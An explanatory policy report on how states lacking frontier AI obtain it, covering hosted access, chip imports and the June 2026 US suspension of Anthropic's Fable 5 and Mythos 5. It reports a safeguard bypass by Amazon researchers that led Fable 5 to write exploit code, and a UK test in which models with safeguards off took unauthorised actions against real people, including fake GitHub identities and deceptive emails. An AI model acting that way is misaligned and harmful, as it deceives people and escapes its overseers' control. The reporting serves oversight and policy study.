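# How states without frontier AI capacity obtain advanced AI from others

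## What it means for a state to have frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. In late 2026, only companies in the United States and China build models at or near that level. Every other state gets advanced AI from someone else: it pays for access to a model abroad, buys or rents the chips to run one, downloads a model that a company has published, recruits people who know how to build models, shares the cost with allies, or copies or steals the technology. Such a state is a recipient state. A supplier state is one whose companies or laws control what recipients get. Today the supplier is usually the United States or China.

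Whether a recipient state "has" frontier AI depends on what it wants the AI for. A state whose tax office can query the best American model has it in one sense, even though it could lose access at any time. A state that wants to train next year's model itself needs power plants, a supply of chips and a large research workforce. People arguing about "sovereign AI", the usual name for national control over the technology, often conflate using a model with being able to train one.

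### What goes into a frontier model

A trained model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights. Chatham House, a London think tank, defines weights as the learned parameters that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable machines can run the model.

Training creates the weights. Software feeds the model text and other data, compares its predictions with the actual data, and adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words), which can take more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Further rounds of training then turn the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions. Inference means running the finished model. Chips use the weights to calculate an answer to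 a question, and the weights don't change.

Both activities use compute, or processing capacity, mainly in specialised AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run in its summary, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measure, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, it completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A run the size of Grok 4's would therefore occupy roughly 145,000 H100s for that long. Developers also need compute for experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

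Running this many chips takes a lot of electricity. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for some 1.5 million American homes. By then, AI data centres worldwide had reached 29.6 gigawatts, which Stanford HAI compares to the peak demand of New York state. Some recipient states have abundant energy, and Chatham House thinks it may give them more leverage than any other ingredient of frontier AI.

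Data is probably the lowest barrier for a state, since much of the raw material is public text from the web. That may change. In one set of projections, Epoch AI estimates that the stock of human-written text will run out between 2026 and 2032, and developers have started to buy private material, as Amazon did from the *New York Times* in 2025. Skilled people are more widely spread than chips. The United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers, but Switzerland and Singapore have more per head, and the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

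Most of the other things a state needs for frontier AI can be bought, but they are expensive. Epoch AI estimates the capital costs of a single data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about $35 billion. Developers recover such sums by selling inference, and the revenue then pays for the next round of training. Even China is weak in AI revenue. Its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

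Inference is expensive in total, and took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, when the company served around a billion users. But its cost grows with use, so a state that needs a little can buy a little. Training is different because a developer has to pay for the whole run before anyone can use the model.

### Use, possession and production

A state can obtain the use of a model, possession of its weights, or the ability to produce its successor.

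Use means sending requests to a model and getting answers back. This is usually done through hosted access, in which the model runs on the provider's computers and the weights never leave them. Hosted access was the most common way to release a notable model in 2025. Developers offered 45 of the 95 models in Stanford HAI's count through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's software. The user needs an internet connection, a contract and staff who know what to ask.

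Possessing a model means holding a copy of its weights. The state can then run the model on its own machines, keep its data at home, alter the model, and continue using it even if the original supplier later objects. To do this, it needs chips, electricity and engineers. A model that was at the frontier when the state obtained it will work just as well two years later, but by then rivals will be using better ones.

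Production is the ability to train the next model. Possessing a model's weights does not give a state this ability, because the weights don't show how to train a better model. Of those 95 notable models, 80 came without their training code and only four came with code under an open-source licence. A state with the weights can adapt the model, sometimes substantially, but to replace it with a new frontier model, the state needs all the ingredients above, and needs them again every year or so.

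Patent examination is one task where a state can benefit from AI just by using it. The OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation* describes a system that finds similar earlier patents, suggests grounds for rejecting an application and answers questions about procedure. An examiner with an application for a new battery electrode, for example, submits the text, gets back a list of earlier patents and possible objections, checks them and decides. The office would gain nothing more in this exchange by owning the model or being able to build one.

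The amount of computing is small too. According to researchers' measurements reproduced by Stanford HAI, GPT-5 at its high setting, one of the most energy-intensive models of 2025, uses about 22 watt-hours for a prompt and answer of roughly 1,000 tokens each. A thousand examiners each sending 50 such prompts a day would use 1.1 megawatt-hours daily, an average draw of about 46 kilowatts. Even if the length of patent documents increased this tenfold, the draw would be under half a megawatt, compared with 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI's fleet.

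The office could need more than use of a model for two reasons. Unpublished applications are confidential, and if the law forbids sending them abroad, the office needs a model running on domestic machines, which may mean holding the weights. It might also come to depend on the system so heavily that an interruption would stop its work, in which case it needs a fallback. Neither is a reason to train a frontier model. The case for producing one is stronger in defence or intelligence, where a government may want abilities that no foreign supplier will sell it, but those are a small part of what states do.

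### How few can build

Most states could not produce a frontier model, and the most visible gap is in funding. Private investment in AI in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, takes both figures from Stanford's index and warns that the Chinese one omits much state-directed funding. The 23-to-1 ratio therefore overstates the American lead over China, though correcting it would not narrow the gap between the United States and other states.

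Brookings also expects capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $700 billion in 2026. This is based on the companies' own figures. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). With Google's $195–205 billion and Meta's $135–145 billion, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720–740 billion before counting Oracle. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a later estimate of up to $828 billion for five companies. The Brookings figure is therefore sound, though now a little low. It also includes spending on things other than AI.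 Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, and the rest of the company also buys warehouses and vans.

The European Union's main response is a tender, opened in July 2026, for up to seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres. Brookings puts the cost of the whole programme at €30 billion, including at least €20 billion in private money that the EU still hopes to attract. The total is about $35 billion at the paper's exchange rate, roughly the cost of the New Carlisle site alone.

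Epoch AI used customs records and production data to trace where AI chips have gone since 2022. It found that 72% of the world's AI compute ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership can differ from location, since an American company can own a data centre in Finland. Despite their earlier strength in scientific supercomputing, Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters by May 2025, according to Epoch AI.

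Counts of notable AI models by country need care because sources differ. For 2025, Brookings, citing South Korea's science ministry, gives 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. Stanford HAI gives 50, 30 and five, with one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Both sets of figures come from a list that Epoch AI maintains by hand. Stanford used the list as it stood on 12 February 2026, and Epoch AI continues to add models from past years, which probably explains Brookings' higher American and Chinese numbers. The South Korean figure changed after the ministry asked Stanford to check again. In April the ministry announced that the count would rise from five to eight, as The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) reported.

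The count is imprecise, since it grew by more than half when a government asked for a second look. It also includes more than frontier models. Epoch AI lists a model if it advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or has historical significance, and Stanford credits it to every country where one of its authors works. A small research model counts as much as a giant one. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg that weights the same list by training compute, the United States and China account for nearly all of the compute.

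South Korea is the strongest candidate for an exception. In August 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it the "clear third" in the world, according to the newspaper Money Today (2026). The minister responsible welcomed the result but acknowledged that there was a long way to go. Brookings judges that Korean models still trail the best American and Chinese ones.

In *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how middle powers should buy AI, Leicht argues that a latecomer could not close the gap because the frontier keeps advancing. The most ambitious projects outside the United States promise to match the capacity it had a year ago. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a state that takes two years to build a cluster big enough for today's largest training run will finish with a twenty-fifth of the compute then used at the frontier.

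There is some evidence for the common argument that clever methods can replace scale. Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from an American non-profit, which used careful data selection to achieve results "comparable" with Grok 4's on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. "Comparable" is generous, since the same report lists scores of 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4 on a mathematics competition for school pupils. Leicht argues that the search for new methods itself needs scale, and that the leading laboratories have repeatedly found them first. That seems likely to hold for the next few years, though the argument rests on track record and a surprise would overturn it. Efficient methods do make good models cheaper for everyone, which helps a state that can accept being somewhat behind the frontier.

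A state can build frontier AI and still depend on others for hardware. The United States relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes virtually every leading AI chip, and on South Korean firms, which make much of the memory used with those chips.

### What to ask of each route

The routes by which a recipient state can get advanced AI differ in four ways. One is what the state must already have. A credit card is enough for some kinds of access, while chips are of little use without a building, a grid connection and people to run them.

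Another is the lag, the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and the recipient obtaining it by a given route. It can be close to zero for a hosted model on the day of its release. For open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a lag of about four months. How much a lag matters depends on the task. A patent office can easily manage with last year's model, but that model may not be enough for a team defending a power grid against attackers who have this year's.

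Revocability, or how easily a supplier can withdraw what it has provided, also matters. Leicht distinguishes three levels of disruption. A supplier may raise its prices or offer a weaker product, which a customer with alternatives can avoid. It may restrict supply to use the computing power elsewhere, and states cannot stockpile inference as they do oil. Or it may cut the customer off. He regards a full cut-off as an extreme measure that would ruin the supplier's credibility, but a brief one has already happened. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings recounts.

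Safeguards are measures that stop a model being used for harm, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and user vetting. Some are part of the weights and others exist only on the provider's servers, so a state that obtains the weights may not get all the safeguards.

The answers bear on which routes a state should combine, and whether it should specialise, align, share or hedge, to use the options in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). The routes themselves are these:

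| Route | What the recipient state gets |
|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers from a model on the provider's computers |
| Importing chips | Hardware for data centres on its own soil |
| Renting compute abroad | Time on chips in another country |
| Open-weight models | A published set of weights to run and change |
| Skilled people | The know-how to train, adapt or run models |
| Theft and distillation | Stolen weights, or a new model trained on another's outputs |
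| Alliances and pooling | A share in what partners buy or build together |

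## Using frontier models hosted abroad

Hosted access requires less of a recipient state than any other route. The state needs no chips or data centres of its own, and a ministry in Lisbon can use the same model as a bank in New York on the day a company releases it to the public. However, the provider sees what users send and can stop serving them at any time. Its government can also order it to stop, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026.

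### From request to answer

Suppose the patent office described earlier uses Anthropic's Fable 5. An examiner pastes in the text of an application, and the office's software sends it over the internet with a key that identifies the account. The request goes to computers run by Anthropic or by a cloud company that resells the model, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Those computers run the model and send back its reply as text. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, points out that the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. If the service ends, the office keeps only the answers it has saved.

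Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to check requests and replies for signs of harm. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. A government programmer checking a login page for errors could therefore end up with the weaker model.

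The provider also keeps records. Anthropic retains customer data for Fable 5 for 30 days, which lets it study attempts to get around the safeguards. It acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this requirement does hurt it with customers. An unpublished patent application submitted to the model would stay in an American company's records for a month.

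Some users don't know that they are sending requests to a foreign model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents can call a model in the background, and that some switch to the newest version automatically. A ministry can come to depend on a foreign model through a product it bought from a local supplier, without signing a contract with the model's developer.

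### What the provider and its government can see and stop

A provider can read the requests and answers it stores, and it knows which account sent each request and when. It can ration use. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers use only half their weekly allowance on it. A provider can also refuse certain subjects, withhold a newer version, close a single account, or suddenly change how the service behaves for everyone. Foreign customers had no say when Anthropic added a classifier in June that made Fable 5 flag harmless coding requests more often.

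The US government sees less, though more than it did before the summer. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant misuse patterns and to share its threat reports with them before publication. A foreign security service that used the model to rehearse an attack might well appear in one of these reports, though the promises don't give officials a feed of ordinary users' requests. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires American providers to produce customer data under a valid legal order, even when the servers are abroad.

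The government can also stop the service by restricting what the company may provide to foreigners. Some providers have promised to resist such orders. Microsoft told its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. Such a promise gives customers some protection, but a lawsuit takes months, and a provider facing criminal penalties will probably comply in the meantime.

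### Public, vetted and testing access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public behind strong filters and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Outside testers had examined the safeguards before the launch. A recipient might therefore deal with the same model on quite different terms:

| Kind of access | Who gets it | What it is for |
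|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone who pays, in countries the provider serves | General work, with all filters on |
| Vetted | Organisations that the provider, and sometimes its government, approves | Usually defensive security work, with fewer filters |
| Testing | A government institute or independent evaluator | Measuring what the model can do and trying to break its safeguards |

One kind of access to a model does not replace another. A testing institute can discover that a model can break into a certain type of network and warn the country's banks, but it cannot lend them the model to search their own systems for weaknesses. A bank with vetted access can search its systems but learns little about the danger to anyone else.

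The terms are also vague in practice. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, criticises "trusted partner" and "preview access" as political designations used in place of technical ones. According to RUSI, some security researchers with special access don't understand what kind of access they have or how far they may probe the model.

### The June 2026 order and its reversal

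Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but held it back from general release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company was already in conflict with the Trump administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

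Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the two models. This covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic employees in the United States. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Because it could not sort its users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models running.

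Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a copy of the letter seen by Reuters and reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials who spoke to the press emphasized the bypass more. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, one said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps for a few weeks. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

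Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow. It said the flaws it had seen in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the exploit that had caused the alarm. It also argued that if governments applied the same standard to everyone, new releases would practically stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process with clear rules.

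The company ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. The government did not publicly disclose a specific threat. The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it, while the official quoted by Axios said the administration had tried and failed to get the launch paused.

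Talks began over the following days, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version meant for the public, remained unavailable.

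The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It had also agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

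### Whether access is an export

Lutnick cited two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the regulations under that Act, lets the Commerce Department send a single company a letter, effective immediately, informing it that it needs a licence because an item might reach foreign military intelligence. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), the department had used such "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

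Export law is hard to apply to hosted models because nothing obviously leaves the country when a foreigner uses one. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring foreign remote access under export law. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

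Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers what the government might be controlling. The model's weights fit best because they are plainly technology. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff, through the rule on deemed exports (controlled technology given to a foreign national inside the country). Individual answers might also count if they contain information needed to develop something on the control list, such as equipment for cyberattacks. To ban every answer to every foreigner, including recipes and tax advice, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute.

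The government could also argue that giving a rival access to a model amounts to handing it over, because the rival can train its own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts this. Export law lets companies give foreign nationals in the United States a program's machine-readable form, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the controlled source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model through its answers probably shouldn't count as releasing the model.

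Rozenshtein nevertheless finds the legal framework plausible on its face, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay describes it as novel and uncertain. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The outcome of such a case is of limited use to a recipient state because a ruling may come too late to prevent a loss of access. Anthropic shut the models down within hours of the letter, and the episode ended before most courts would have scheduled a hearing.

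### What users outside the United States lost

Most people abroad lost little, because they could still use Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. An office that wanted document summaries would hardly have noticed. Organisations that had built Fable 5 into their software had more trouble, since they had to find every tool that called it and check that a substitute worked and met their legal obligations.

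Network defenders lost the most. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on Europe, argues that an order meant to prevent cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept an earlier preview version of Mythos, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was cut off. ENISA probably lost promised access rather than a tool it was already using, because it did not begin testing the model until September.

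The order made no exception for allies. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but British users lost access along with everyone else.

Buying from two suppliers is the usual protection against an interruption, but a second American supplier protects a state much less against a decision by the US government than against a company's failure or a price rise. In this case, a second supplier would have helped for the first two weeks. Then, on 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. For several days, most foreign users could get neither Anthropic's newest public model nor OpenAI's.

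The French government's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, regards the suspension as the "kill switch" that Europeans had long worried about. In *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the council recalls that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and that a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions. It still thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software is unlikely. That seems right, but frontier models are different, partly because officials see them as weapons. The day the controls ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

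### Who gets the restricted models

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for vetted access to Mythos. It began in April 2026 with more than forty organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and they may use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. Anthropic then planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It did not publish a full list, but CPO Magazine found that NATO, South Korea's internet security agency KISA, the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Telecom, and the American identity firm Okta had confirmed they would join.

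The June order interrupted this expansion. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and at the end of June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for the rest, including its partners abroad. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, the expansion plan remained in place, although the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity models, and it was quicker to include Europeans. In May, while Anthropic's talks with the European Commission were less advanced, OpenAI offered vetted European defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version of its model. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* describes the offer as competition with Anthropic as well as diplomacy. If so, rivalry between suppliers helps recipients, at least while the suppliers' government lets them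 compete.

In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found with AI. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government would now decide which organisations could have the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and would have to explicitly approve the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* gives both accounts and sides with CNBC's sources.

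The denial covers only the approval of releases, so it could be true even if officials are vetting customers. The evidence that they approved customers is firm for Mythos 5, because Lutnick's letter of 26 June had an annex listing the organisations allowed to have it. The evidence for a standing system that covers both companies is weaker and rests on anonymous sources. Still, a company that has just lost its best product for nineteen days has good reason to treat a voluntary request as an instruction.

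The rules that might settle the question are not public. On 4 August, the leading American AI companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework that the June executive order had called for. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration does not plan to publish it. She writes that developers may hand over closed models for a review of up to 30 days if the models are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks. Neither condition is clearly defined, and the list of trusted partners is also unpublished. A foreign government therefore can't find out what would qualify its agencies for access or disqualify them.

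The case of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, shows how slow vetted access can be. Anthropic offered it Mythos around the beginning of June, and the two sides then had to agree on what Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* calls "secure access" arrangements on the European side. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA did not get the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

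That was three months after the release of Mythos 5 and five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, so hosted access to restricted models can lose its main advantage, which is getting frontier capabilities sooner. This comparison somewhat overstates how close open models are to the frontier. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* judges that the best Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

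Few foreign bodies can therefore be shown to have used the restricted models by late 2026. ENISA and the UK's AI Security Institute are the clearest cases. NATO and the South Korean organisations had confirmed places in Glasswing before the June order, but that does not prove they had Mythos 5 running.

### What recipients can offer or demand

Britain offers AI developers skilled testing in return for access to their models. Its AI Security Institute had hands-on access to Mythos by May, when apparently no EU government or company did. Developers benefit because an outside government's verdict is more credible than their own and its testers find problems that they missed.

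The institute has also been able to test models with important safeguards off. In July, it evaluated Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol this way, with internet access. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The actions came from a few connected behaviours, according to Nolan, and the researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real systems. In response, the institute started work on new network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

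The UK thus learns early what the models can do, on terms no paying customer could get. But it has no right to this access, which depends on the goodwill of two companies and the US government. Its usefulness to Anthropic did not exempt it from the Commerce Department's June order.

The EU relies more on law. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the model may pose a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model, with independent experts if it wishes. The office can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. These powers became enforceable in August 2026, and a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

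IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesperson said in May that once the powers took effect, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed". ENISA got access a month after the powers took effect. The timing suggests the threat may have helped, but the Commission credited "constructive collaboration", and Anthropic had made its offer well before August.

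Articles 91 and 92 are also limited as a way of obtaining AI, because they let a regulator inspect a model but don't entitle a Portuguese hospital or a Polish grid operator to use it. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover a model kept out of Europe. If Washington forbade the access that Brussels demanded, the company would have to break one law or the other, and the American penalties are criminal as well as financial. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. The UK institute can't fine anyone, which may be one reason it got access earlier.

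A state also needs people and secure facilities to make use of access. The EU's *AI and Cyber Action plan factsheet* (July 2026) promises a blueprint for European access to the most advanced cyber models, secure environments for testing them, and a European capacity to evaluate them. Britain had most of this in place before Mythos existed.

Other states can offer money, energy, minerals or political support, but it is unclear how much access they get in return. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on supply chains for AI and critical minerals, in the same weeks that their citizens were barred from Fable 5. A UAE official, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that strategic partners should help set the standards for controlling such technologies instead of having controls imposed on them.

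### Whether the restrictions are justified

There is a serious security case for restricting some models. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test. If everyone gets such a model on the same day, attackers can use it at once, while defenders have to find the flaws, write the repairs and install them on thousands of machines. Giving the model to defenders first gives them time to do this. Anthropic has also reported actual misuse by a foreign state. It says that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

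This supports Glasswing better than it supports the order of 12 June. Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5 to vetted organisations, and the bypass concerned Fable 5. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from models still on sale, one of them Chinese. The order also took the models away from the American and allied defenders who were supposed to have the head start. The order would be easier to justify if officials had evidence of a wider bypass that they could not reveal. But they agreed to restore Fable 5 after 18 days, once it had a better classifier, which suggests that engineers could fix the problem.

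The Atlantic Council objects mainly to the procedure. The public has never seen the criteria, the negotiations were private, and export controls normally target particular uses of a technology. The Council slightly overstates its case in saying that the department tied the order to no specific use, since Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence. But he applied the restriction to all foreigners everywhere, whatever they were doing. The Council proposes published criteria for restricting a model, a technical review by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before any restriction, and a written finding of broad harm that Congress would see within 48 hours. Emergency orders would lapse after thirty days unless the government renewed them with new evidence.

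These reforms would help foreign customers indirectly by making American policy more predictable. But they would not give foreign governments notice, a right of appeal or a say in the criteria, and the thirty-day limit would not have shortened the June shutdown.

RUSI pays more attention to those excluded from access. It accepts that there are good reasons to give users different levels of access, but objects that companies and officials set those levels case by case, without published standards. Each company then has to negotiate alone with Washington, which makes it easy to pressure. Excluded countries turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, or try to build their own. RUSI wants governments and companies to agree on common definitions of access and published criteria for reviews and trusted status, starting with minimum disclosure rules. It concedes that setting standards often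 takes longer than turning access into a national security matter.

A common standard would most help countries like South Korea or Estonia, which have competent security agencies but neither Britain's testing institute nor the EU's power to fine. But Washington would have to give up some discretion, and it had little reason to after the summer of 2026. It had obtained new commitments from Anthropic and kept the power to reimpose the controls, and the EU had kept negotiating for access to Mythos.

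## Importing chips and building data centres: the Gulf agreements

A state that doesn't want to rely on computers abroad can import AI chips and build its own data centres. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are probably the most ambitious of the recipient states trying this. Both have money, land and cheap energy, but the chips they want are mostly Nvidia's, and US export rules cover the most advanced ones, even those made in Taiwan. The two governments have therefore had to negotiate with Washington for chips that US companies can order without such negotiations.

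### How a chip deal works

The US-UAE deal began with an agreement between the two governments, announced when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a summary of four short paragraphs, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). The United States promised to support a 1-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus that would meet American security standards. The two governments also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and to set up a working group within 30 days.

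The summary contains no chip numbers. According to people who knew the draft terms, cited in a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025), the draft let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest and might build their own data centres in the UAE.

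Even with an agreement like this, the seller can't ship chips without a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. BIS considers who will receive the chips and who will use them, and it can attach conditions to the licence, for example on site security or reporting. If the buyer breaks these conditions, BIS can refuse the next licence.

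Washington also expects investment in return. Under the draft, G42 had to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built at home. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* now puts the country's total commitment to the partnership at $1.4 trillion. As a political concession, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

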